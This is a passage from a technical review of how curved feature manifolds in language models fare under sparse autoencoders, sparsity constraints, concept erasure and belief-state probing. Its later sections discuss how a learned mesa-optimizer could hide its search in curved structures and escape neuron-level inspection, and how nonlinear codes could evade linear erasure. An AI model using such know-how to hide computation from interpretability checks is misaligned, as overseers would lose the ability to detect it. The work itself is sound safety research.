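The clustering that found the weekday circle grouped similar directions. This works when tiles are packed closely, but not in general. Under compact capture, the directions that span a circle can be perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of zero. With eight tiles on a circle, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.71, but those two steps apart have a similarity of zero and those on opposite sides have a similarity of −1.

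Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which directions are active together. They record each direction as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of directions. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how directions i and j affect each other's chances of being active. With all other directions held fixed, switching j on multiplies the odds that i is active by e^(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about seven, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about seven.

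The model also removes indirect associations. Directions for "ocean" and "sunburn" may often be active together only because both topics appear in texts about beaches. If a direction for "beach" explains the whole association, the coupling between the other two is zero.

Capture should produce positive couplings, because the whole group is active at every point. Shattering should produce negative ones, because when the direction for one patch is active, the others are not. The method therefore groups directions with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether the activation strengths within a group vary along only a few dimensions. The check is needed because mutual exclusion alone doesn't imply a manifold. For example, directions for seven languages would also exclude one another, but they don't form a circle.

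One test on Llama used three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three sets clearly, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. The test covered only nine directions, and it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler measure.

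When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But the researchers found dilution in Llama, which produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings and makes groups hard to identify. They describe grouping after training as "a workaround, not a solution".

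### Tiling at the expense of rare features

Grouping can bring together directions that belong to the same manifold, but it can't recover features for which the dictionary has no direction. Michaud and colleagues asked whether larger SAEs might keep adding latents to cover common manifolds instead of finding rare features.

They treat training as the division of a budget of N directions. Feature i, counting from the most common, occurs with probability pᵢ, and its loss depends on the number nᵢ of directions it receives. If every feature is simply present or absent, it needs only one direction, and an SAE with N directions finds the N most common features. A manifold can benefit from more. In their model, frequency and loss follow power laws:

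pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and L(n) ∝ n^−β

A large α means that feature frequency falls quickly down the list. A small β means that extra tiles keep reducing the loss slowly, with no clear stopping point.

The best division is one where an extra direction would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went. For feature i, that reduction is proportional to pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β), which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

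If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary, however large it is, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and each of the others needed one direction. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million directions found just 3 million features.

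Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on two unknown numbers. To estimate one of them, α, Michaud and colleagues measured how often the directions in Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, are active. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents between 0.57 and 0.74, from which they suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their own formula is 1 + α, so the measurements, taken literally, make α negative, which would be the harmless case. They also point out that tiling itself distorts these frequencies, so the measurement can't settle the question.

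To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 directions on some of them. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it does in language models when the weekday feature varies in intensity, the SAEs learned the axes of the space instead of tiling the shape, and the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension.

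A likely reason is that these SAEs activate a direction only above a fixed threshold. Suppose a direction is active when a point's component along it exceeds 0.9. At radius 1, it covers points within 26 degrees on either side. At radius 2, it covers 63 degrees on either side, and at radius 0.5, it is never active. No single threshold gives a narrow tile at every radius. TopK SAEs compare directions with one another instead, so they may not have this problem. The experiments with a varying radius used only SAEs with thresholds.

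Heavy tiling should also leave many nearly parallel directions in a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues found few in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In some, between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. An image model had many more, though some may be duplicates.

Overall, the evidence is against runaway tiling of simple curves. Character count is one of the most common variables in text, yet Haiku's representation of it took up only ten directions in a dictionary of 10 million. Manifolds with more dimensions could still take up many more directions. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that, across 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, the curvature and dimension of activations help predict how fast reconstruction improves with dictionary size. This suggests that geometry affects how much a larger dictionary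 helps, but it doesn't show how many rare features the dictionary misses.

### Methods that look for the shape directly

Several methods search for manifolds without first breaking them into directions. Those that use labels show manifolds most clearly, but only for concepts the researcher already has in mind.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the linear probe. Instead of fixing the target in advance, Modell's method searches for functions of a concept, such as the year, that a linear probe can predict well. It finds the most predictable function f₁, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction u that goes with each function, and the manifold is

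φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For points on a plain circle, the method would find the sine and cosine of the angle.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B's representations of about 29,500 songs, films and books. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the release year, and further functions separated the decades. He also steered the model by adding points from the curve to its activations. This made the model more likely to give the target year or a nearby one. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14.

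The method needs a labelled value for every example and, for large models, perhaps tens of thousands of examples. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates are not independent of genre, since a disco song probably dates from the 1970s. The resulting curve may therefore include some information about genre.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a list of candidate shapes. Each shape specifies how far apart any two labels should be. On a circle of radius 1, dates half a year apart should be 2 units apart, and dates three months apart should be 1.41. The method finds the linear projection W whose distances come closest to these targets by minimising

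Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

where y is the label and d is the target distance. It then compares the candidates on new data.

This allows a direct comparison between, say, a circle and a line. Tiblias and colleagues found that a model can arrange the same dates differently depending on the question that follows. Adding noise to the subspaces they identified impaired the model's answers, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. However, the scores of different shapes are often too close to tell which fits best without further statistical tests. The method also can't discover a shape missing from the list, and the standard version uses only three dimensions, so it would miss many of the ripples in a curve like Haiku's.

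Unsupervised methods need no labels, but they make assumptions of their own. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the directions of an SAE with quadratic functions. The simplest useful case adds two squared readings:

(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular axes in the plane of a circle of radius 1, this equals cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every point. One dictionary entry can therefore respond equally to all seven days, whereas adding two ordinary directions only gives a third direction. A researcher finds which day an activation represents by projecting it onto the entry's axes. The published examples, from the language model Qwen 3.5, include one entry that responds to years.

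Squaring removes the sign, so each entry gives the same value for an activation and its negative. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when both ends of an axis belong to one concept. But toy models of superposition often store two unrelated features in opposite directions, and a quadratic entry on that axis would respond to both. A quadratic entry also identifies an ellipse-like region, and a curve may occupy only part of it.

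In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into Gaussian regions using a mixture of factor analysers. This method describes an activation by the centre of its region and an offset along a few local directions. They must choose the number of regions and local directions beforehand, and they used up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, steering towards a region's centre usually worked better than steering with SAE directions.

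Complex concepts such as emotions still spread over several neighbouring regions, so this approach also tiles the manifold, but with larger tiles. Evaluations need to account for this. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, represents each concept by its best-scoring region, which may leave out much of a concept that spans several.

Superposition is a harder problem for this approach. An SAE can represent a weekday and a month in the same activation by adding one direction for each, so 19 directions cover all 84 combinations. A method that assigns each activation to one region might need a separate region for each combination, unless the local directions capture some of the variation. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such methods recover the combined shape of all the active concepts rather than the manifold of each one. When they trained a mixture of factor analysers on Llama,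 it explained only about 55% of the variance, compared with more than 85% for most of their SAEs.

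## What monosemanticity constraints do to curved representations

Finding a manifold after training is laborious, and every method either needs labels or relies on its own assumptions. Some researchers therefore constrain training so that each neuron, direction or weight has one meaning. They have shown that neurons in language models trained this way are easier to label, but they have rarely checked how the constraints affect circles and other curved representations. The best direct evidence comes from one small network that adds numbers. For the other constraints, one has to infer much of the effect from what each constraint rewards or forbids.

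### One circle, eight neurons

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons can be active at once, and their activations usually can't be negative. Storing a circle as a cosine and a sine conflicts with both constraints, but another representation of the circle can satisfy them.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle θ, with midnight at 0° and 15° for each hour. Eight neurons have preferred angles φ spaced 45° apart, and each has the activation

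max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos 45°)

At 1:20 a.m., θ is 20°. The neuron at 0° has an activation of 0.233, the neuron at 45° has 0.199, and the other six are at zero. Each neuron looks monosemantic. For example, the one at 0° is active only between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., so a researcher would probably label it "around midnight" and stop investigating.

Together, the neurons still encode the time quite precisely. We can read it by adding one arrow per neuron, where each arrow points at the neuron's preferred angle and is as long as its activation. At 1:20 a.m., the arrows sum to (0.373, 0.141), which points to 20.7°, or 1:23 a.m.

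| True angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron at 0° | 0.293 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Neuron at 45° | 0 | 0.112 | 0.199 | 0.259 | 0.293 |
| Decoded angle | 0° | 12.5° | 20.7° | 28.2° | 45° |

The decoded time is never wrong by more than about ten minutes, and this precision comes from the sizes of the activations. Knowing only which neurons were active would not be enough to tell 1:20 a.m. from 2:30 a.m. A limit of one active neuron would cause larger errors, because 1:20 a.m. and 10:40 p.m. would both leave only the neuron at 0° active, with an activation of 0.233.

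However, the circle now bends through several dimensions. If all times are equally common, the wave that completes one period around the circle explains 46% of the variance across the eight neurons, and waves with two and three periods explain another 32% and 16%. A plot of the two leading dimensions would still look almost perfectly round. The next layer can also still add three hours, simply by passing each neuron's activation on to its neighbour.

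Theoretical work predicts this kind of code in much simpler networks that learn to give similar, non-negative outputs to similar inputs. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) reports that for inputs on a circle, the best solution with very many neurons consists of truncated cosines, like those in the example. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) explains why the neurons divide up the inputs. Two non-negative output vectors have a dot product of zero only if no neuron is active in both, so dissimilar inputs need separate sets of neurons.

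*Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) confirms the pattern in a trained network. When the inputs lay on rings, each output neuron learned to respond to one stretch of a ring, and the outputs spread over many dimensions although the inputs occupied only two. Sparse autoencoders tile manifolds in much the same way, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that brains, too, typically represent continuous quantities with overlapping groups of neurons. Activation sparsity therefore seems more likely to make neurons tile a circle than to destroy the circle.

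### Language models with few active neurons

One of the first attempts to build activation sparsity into a language model was the softmax linear unit, a fairly gentle method that researchers at Anthropic tried in 2022. It exponentiates the neurons' inputs, then multiplies each original input by its share of the exponentiated total. Inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), briefly summarizing that work in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report that more neurons responded to a single concept and that language modelling did not suffer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, relay the Anthropic team's own caveat that lower activity can mask a neuron's extra meanings without removing them. The values of 0.04 are small but not zero, so a later layer with large weights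 could still use them.

Newer models apply a strict cut-off. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 entries in each activation vector and set the rest to zero. They phased in the limit over the first fifth of training and left the last two layers unconstrained.

The entropy of a neuron's activity over the vocabulary measures how specialised the neuron is, with lower scores for neurons that respond to fewer words. The constrained layers scored 6 to 7, while an ordinary model scored above 9 in its first layers and 8 to 9 near its output. But a neuron that covers part of a circle would also score low, because it responds to only a few neighbouring values, so the measure can't distinguish it from a neuron for a separate concept.

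Takahashi and colleagues also steered the models by raising the activations of single neurons. Raising one they had labelled "number" filled a story with words such as "five", "fourteen" and "seventeen". This neuron evidently promotes number words in general, so the model must distinguish five from fourteen in some other way. They did not investigate whether it uses a curve, separate neurons or the sizes of several activations.

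The constraint also hurt performance more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest. In the 24-layer model with 1,024 entries, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.8 to 15.0. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 56% to 31%, where guessing would give about 25%. They describe the losses on this benchmark as small. A circle might be missing from such a model simply because the model had lost the ability that needed it.

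Korznikov and colleagues trained an even sparser model, with five layers, on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. To test how interpretable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to classify 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 67% for those in an ordinary model with equally wide layers.

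The neuron at 0° in the clock example would get a perfect score on this test, because the description "between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m." correctly predicts whether it is active at any time of day. But the description leaves out how the activation varies within that range and how the neuron combines with its neighbours. A high score is good evidence that a neuron has a coherent range, but it doesn't establish that the neuron is a complete feature.

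The constraint also doesn't apply to the residual stream, where a circle could reappear in its original form. Each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If the eight neurons in the example add vectors that point in different directions around a plane, their sum is the same (0.373, 0.141) as before. The residual stream then contains the whole circle, even though each neuron responds to only part of it.

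Korznikov and colleagues found that small groups of neurons, with a median size of 12, could reproduce most of the individual predictions they tested. These tests switched off the other neurons but left the attention heads running, so they don't rule out a curved representation that attention uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of the sparse layers by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Sparse neurons that were often active together came to share more of the new layer's neurons than those that were rarely active together. Neighbouring tiles on a circle are often active together and opposite ones never are, so compression might preserve some of the circle's order. This is an inference, because neither this group nor Takahashi and colleagues tested for circles or curves in their main experiments. The group has publicly released 35 of these models, most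 of them sparse, so such a test would be fairly easy.

### Sparse weights

A limit on weights restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights set to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at most points in the network. With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels, but it leaves room for a circular representation, which needs only two.

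The clearest geometric result concerns nested lists. The model should write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a list within a list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the average to a single channel. The size of this average represents the nesting depth, and a later attention head compares it with a threshold.

The bracket counter represents depth as a position along a line, so weight sparsity seems to have produced the simplest possible geometry in this case. There are only three depths (outside a list, in a list and in a nested list), few enough to fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues had argued that one dimension is too few for the 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the bracket counter doesn't show that weight sparsity would also straighten the representation of a longer scale.

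The channel's value also depends on context length as well as nesting depth, because the head takes an average. One opening bracket in 20 tokens gives the same value as two in 40. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long nested list would mislead the model, and it did write one closing bracket where two were needed. Long nested lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. A researcher who had labelled the channel from short examples would not have expected this failure.

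To find out how much information the sizes of activations carry, Gao and colleagues limited each feature to two values. This worked for many of their simple tasks, but some features did not seem reducible in this way. The nesting channel takes three values, and the values of some channels that guide attention increase steadily over the course of the text. In the clock example, the same limit would turn a precise time into a three-hour range.

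The results of this test were noisy. With the total number of parameters held constant, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but their features were generally harder to reduce to two values. A stricter limit on nonzero weights may therefore move information from the pattern of connections into the sizes of activations, which continuous codes depend on.

Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several neurons or channels that had other roles as well, particularly in harder tasks. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups may help the model, or that their models were too narrow. A circular representation is another possible explanation, since its cosine and sine are hard to interpret separately. Plotting the members of each group against one another would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao and colleagues do not report such plots.

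Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the individual weights of such models. They set one weight at a time to zero, collected the texts where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short yes-or-no rule for whether the weight matters at each token. A weight passed if restoring it only on tokens that met the rule recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only on the other tokens recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on new text.

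| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on code | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Weight sparsity clearly helps, though most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Looser criteria give higher figures, and the paper's abstract reports 12% to 31%.

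The test works better for tiles than for smooth coordinates. A weight on the "around midnight" neuron matters only between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is easy to state as a rule. A weight on the cosine of the time matters to some degree at almost every hour, so a yes-or-no rule describes it badly even if its role in the calculation is simple. The unexplained weights could therefore include parts of curved representations, but the test can't identify them.

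### Circles under a locality penalty

The most direct test of a constraint on a circle predates these language models. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, assigned each neuron a place on a plane and made long connections expensive. The network minimised

prediction error + λ Σ d·|w|

where w is a weight, d is the length of the connection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases carried a similar cost. During training, the researchers also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the connections. The aim was to make a network divide into visible modules.

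A network trained with a penalty on both the size and the length of its connections learned to add modulo 59 perfectly. It represented each number with a vector of 32 entries and had three modules after training. When the numbers were plotted using only the entries that fed a given module, they formed a circle for two of the modules and a three-dimensional bow tie for the third. The penalty therefore did not prevent the network from arranging the numbers in circles.

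The penalty aligned the circles with individual neurons, so they were visible directly. In ordinary networks, researchers have to look for the right plane with a method such as principal component analysis. Liu and colleagues think the alignment probably occurred because the penalty also applied to the vectors for the numbers.

A penalty on absolute values strongly favours aligning a circle with the coordinate axes. For a circle of radius 1 that lies in the plane of two coordinate axes, the absolute values of a point's coordinates add up to 1.27 on average. For the same circle in a randomly oriented plane of a 32-dimensional space, they add up to about 4.5. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour any orientation.

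Aligning a circle with individual neurons makes it easier to find, but one neuron alone doesn't identify a point on it. If the cosine neuron reads 0.5, the point could be at 60° or −60°, and only the sine neuron distinguishes them. The modules also depended on one another, since removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This result fits better with the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, in which only the sum of the circles' scores singles out the right answer, than with Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting. In a majority vote, two correct votes out of three should still win.

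Two of their other experiments suggest that the constraint may sometimes make a code less linear. In one, a small transformer was given one example of the rule y = w·x and had to apply the same w to a new x. Earlier work had found that transformers encode w linearly in this kind of task. In the constrained network, no single neuron determined w exactly, but certain pairs of neurons encoded information about it nonlinearly. However, this compares different networks, and the evidence is a set of plots without interventions.

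In the other experiment, a network learned to combine the 24 reorderings of four objects, using nine neurons to represent each reordering. Liu and colleagues tried to obtain the neurons' values by a linear map from the 3×3 matrices that mathematicians use for the same reorderings, but the best fit left 56% of the values' squared size unexplained. They concluded that the code was partly nonlinear, but this doesn't follow, because one of the nine neurons encodes only whether a reordering is even or odd. That property is itself a linear representation, but no linear map can extract it from the 3×3 matrices. The network may have combined several linear representations.

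The modular addition result is good evidence that a monosemanticity constraint need not remove circles. But the network was tiny, and the margin result for modular addition showed that circles can solve the task very efficiently. A language model that can do its task well without a particular circle might respond differently to the constraint.

### Erasing what linear probes can read

Linear concept erasure instead constrains a network by removing a concept from its activations. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced a widely used method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), in 2023. It changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier trained on them can beat a constant guess. This requires the average activation to be the same for every value of the concept.

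If groups of inputs have the same average activation, a linear classifier gives them the same average score. Under standard training losses, varying the scores around that average raises the loss at least as much as it lowers it, so the classifier does best by giving every input the same score.

Linear erasure with LEACE also works on curved representations. The seven weekdays on a circle have seven different averages, and making these averages equal means removing the plane that contains them. LEACE removes every dimension in which the averages differ, so for a curve that bends through six dimensions it removes all six, along with anything else stored in them.

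The result depends on how the researcher labels the data. If the labels are the numbers 1 to 7, from Monday to Sunday, instead of seven categories, LEACE removes only the direction that correlates with this number. The other axis of the circle remains, with Thursday at 1, Wednesday and Friday at 0.62, Tuesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Monday and Sunday at −0.90. A linear probe can no longer predict the day's number, but it can still distinguish Thursday from Sunday.

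Linear erasure has no effect on some codes. Suppose a network represents "false" by points at distance 1 from the centre of a plane and "true" by points at distance 2, with every angle equally common. Both groups have their average at the centre, so LEACE removes nothing. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, would predict the same probability for every point.

The value is still easy for a network to read. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x| + |y|, which is at most 1.41 for "false" and at least 2 for "true", so a threshold between these numbers separates the two groups. The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with standard losses, but other straight cuts can do better than chance. For example, the rule "true if x is greater than 1" is right 67% of the time if both values are equally common, because only points on the outer circle lie beyond that line.

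The even spread of angles protects the value from LEACE, but a code that uses size along a fixed direction lacks this protection. The nesting channel in the model of Gao and colleagues has a different average for each depth, so LEACE would erase it. In the two-token onion code, all hidden states lie on one line, so erasing the second token would also erase the first.

If developers penalised a network during training whenever a linear probe succeeded, a code based on distance from the centre would avoid the penalty and still be useful to later layers. This follows from the mathematics, but it doesn't show that training would find such a code. A test would need to apply the penalty throughout training, then use both linear probes and probes that can detect distance.

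### The cost of keeping neighbours apart

An orthogonality penalty discourages overlap between the directions for different features, for example by adding up the squared dot products of all pairs:

Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j

Limiting overlap between unrelated features reduces interference. On a manifold, however, the overlap between neighbours carries information, because it makes the representation of Tuesday more similar to that of Wednesday than to that of Friday.

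Making only neighbouring values perpendicular would require no extra dimensions, but the result could be useless. In a plane, each month would have to be a quarter turn from the last, so January, May and September would land on the same point. A more sensible requirement is that no two values have directions with a positive dot product. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions. The table compares the number of dimensions needed to meet this requirement with the numbers needed for a curve and for giving every value its own perpendicular direction.

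| | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 150 character counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| No positive overlap | 4 | 6 | 75 |
| All at right angles | 7 | 12 | 150 |

The figure of six dimensions for character counts comes from Haiku. Separating the weekdays adds few dimensions, but separating the character counts would multiply the number of dimensions by at least twelve, and the resulting code would not represent that 41 is close to 42.

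Whether a penalty would force this change depends on how many dimensions the network has available. For seven directions of length 1 in a plane, the smallest possible penalty is 17.5, which seven evenly spaced points on a circle achieve. The minimum falls to 9.3 in three dimensions and to zero in seven. The penalty can therefore be reduced by spreading the weekdays over more dimensions, but if other features already occupy those dimensions, no other arrangement has a lower penalty than the circle.

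Ordinary training can also push values apart. In many classification networks, the vectors for P possible answers end up equally far from one another, a pattern called neural collapse, which takes P − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead arrange the answers on a circle in two dimensions. For a modulus of 59, neural collapse would take 58. An orthogonality penalty on such a network would have to overcome a strong tendency to place the answers in two dimensions.

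Even a successful penalty would affect only the layer where it applies. If every number has its own perpendicular direction, a linear map can still send those directions to any set of points, including points on a circle. Networks trained on modular addition start with a separate input dimension for each number, and their first layer of weights maps the numbers onto circles.

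## Whether complex computation could reside in these structures

One reason to want readable networks is that researchers could then notice if training had produced a dangerous procedure. If curved representations survive a monosemanticity constraint, such a procedure might use them and go unnoticed. Spelled out, the worry has four premises:

1. Networks compute with curved structures and don't merely store values on them.
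2. Monosemanticity constraints leave these structures in place.
3. The structures can hold something as complex as learned search.
4. Researchers who inspect a network one neuron or direction at a time would miss it.

If all four are true, every part of a network could have a clear label while the network runs a search that nobody has seen. This can be called the relocation argument, because the search moves to where the constraint doesn't apply.

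Networks that add using angles support the claim about computing with curves, as do the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare two curves. Circles persisted under a constraint in the one small network where researchers looked for them. Labelling a neuron "frequency 42" doesn't show that it helps with addition. The argument also depends on the claim about search, which has much less support.

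### The concern about learned search

The concern is older than most work on feature manifolds. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is a search of this kind through possible weights. When it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

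"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers. A network may become an optimizer without its developers intending it, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors, or it may learn to seek red things. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

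By this definition, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do this. Identifying an optimizer therefore requires examining the system's internals, and the relocation argument describes one way that could fail. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimizer need not be a separate "subagent" within the network, so there may be no single component to find.

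A limited search found no one who explicitly makes the relocation argument about manifolds. The closest discussion, in the comments on the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, concerns "tacit" representation. A system tacitly represents a goal or rule if it behaves accordingly but no part of it encodes that goal or rule. One commenter wrote that the post had made them think agents represent their goals this way, which would make agents much harder to interpret. Answering a different question about how to define tacit representation formally, the post's author suggested that a chess program could rank moves with an explicit rule or with a parallel search, and that the search was "maybe" more tacit.

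A circular manifold has an unusual shape, but it is still an explicit representation that researchers can find and edit. A tacit goal would have no explicit representation to find, so evidence about circles has little bearing on it.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The richest geometry that theory predicted in transformers and researchers then found represents uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process has states that an observer can't see. At each step it produces a token and may change state. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer must track how probable each hidden state is. These probabilities are called the observer's belief state.

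The main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state has one token that it produces about 77% of the time. The table gives the probability that the process produces A while moving from one state to another.

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

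If η is the current belief and T the table for the token that appears, the new belief is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

Suppose all three states are equally likely and the first token is A. Multiplying each row by 1/3 and adding up the columns gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. Dividing by their sum gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.975. If B comes next instead, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order matters, because B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

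The three probabilities add up to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Any token can follow any other, so each copy contains smaller copies, and the possible beliefs form a fractal.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. It saw only the tokens and learned only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to fit a map from its final activations to the correct beliefs,

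b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the activation and b the belief. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. Plotted in the triangle, the activations reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs can fit patterns that aren't really there, so the researchers ran two checks, which showed that the fractal came from the activations. The error was similar when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point landed near the centre of the triangle.

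The intricate fractal lies in a plane. Each row of W is a direction, and the value along it is the probability of one hidden state. A researcher who knows the states can read these probabilities with ordinary linear probes, which counts against the premise that such a structure would escape inspection. Someone who didn't know the states would still have to work out what the directions mean.

### Beliefs spread over several layers

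A second process was harder to read. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then repeats. An observer who joins midway has to work out both the position in the cycle and the bits so far. The observer can hold 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. For example, the first and second bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer needs to remember different things at each point.

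Shai and colleagues recovered these beliefs from all the layers together, but couldn't recover them from any single layer. Distances between beliefs explained the distances between the recovered points with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer therefore keeps information that matters only for predicting later tokens.

This result supports the relocation argument more strongly than the fractal does. An SAE trained on one layer of this network would capture only part of the structure.

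The linear layout is not inevitable either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights a researcher, Rick Goldstein, chose by hand. It solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Ordinary training found a linear solution, but a constraint that penalised linear readability might favour a nonlinear one.

### Testing whether the beliefs matter

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers contain a circuit for updating beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that attention can use to carry out a restricted form of the update, and reports that transformers behave as the theory predicts. So researchers can work out at least some of the mechanism that produces the geometry.

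In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the beliefs. They trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of two simple automata that each took the other's output as input. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both automata with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two sets of beliefs lay in separate subspaces. Replacing the belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief.

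Partly replacing a belief produced intermediate predictions. In a similar test on Llama's weekday circle, moving halfway to the next day barely changed the predicted time. The belief subspaces, by contrast, seem to have usable values throughout. However, the method didn't work for every process.

Keeping the two beliefs separate also takes fewer dimensions. Suppose each automaton has three hidden states and the second has two possible outputs. A general joint belief about both automata and the second one's latest output would need 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need only 2 + 5 = 7. Pressure to save space therefore doesn't necessarily make a network harder to interpret. Here it favours a code that researchers can separate into parts, although in the small recurrent networks that learned the onion code, a lack of space seems to have favoured an inseparable one.

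### Beliefs in a pretrained language model

All these transformers were trained on data from artificial processes. The best evidence from a pretrained language model is in *The Shape of Beliefs*, in which Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution.

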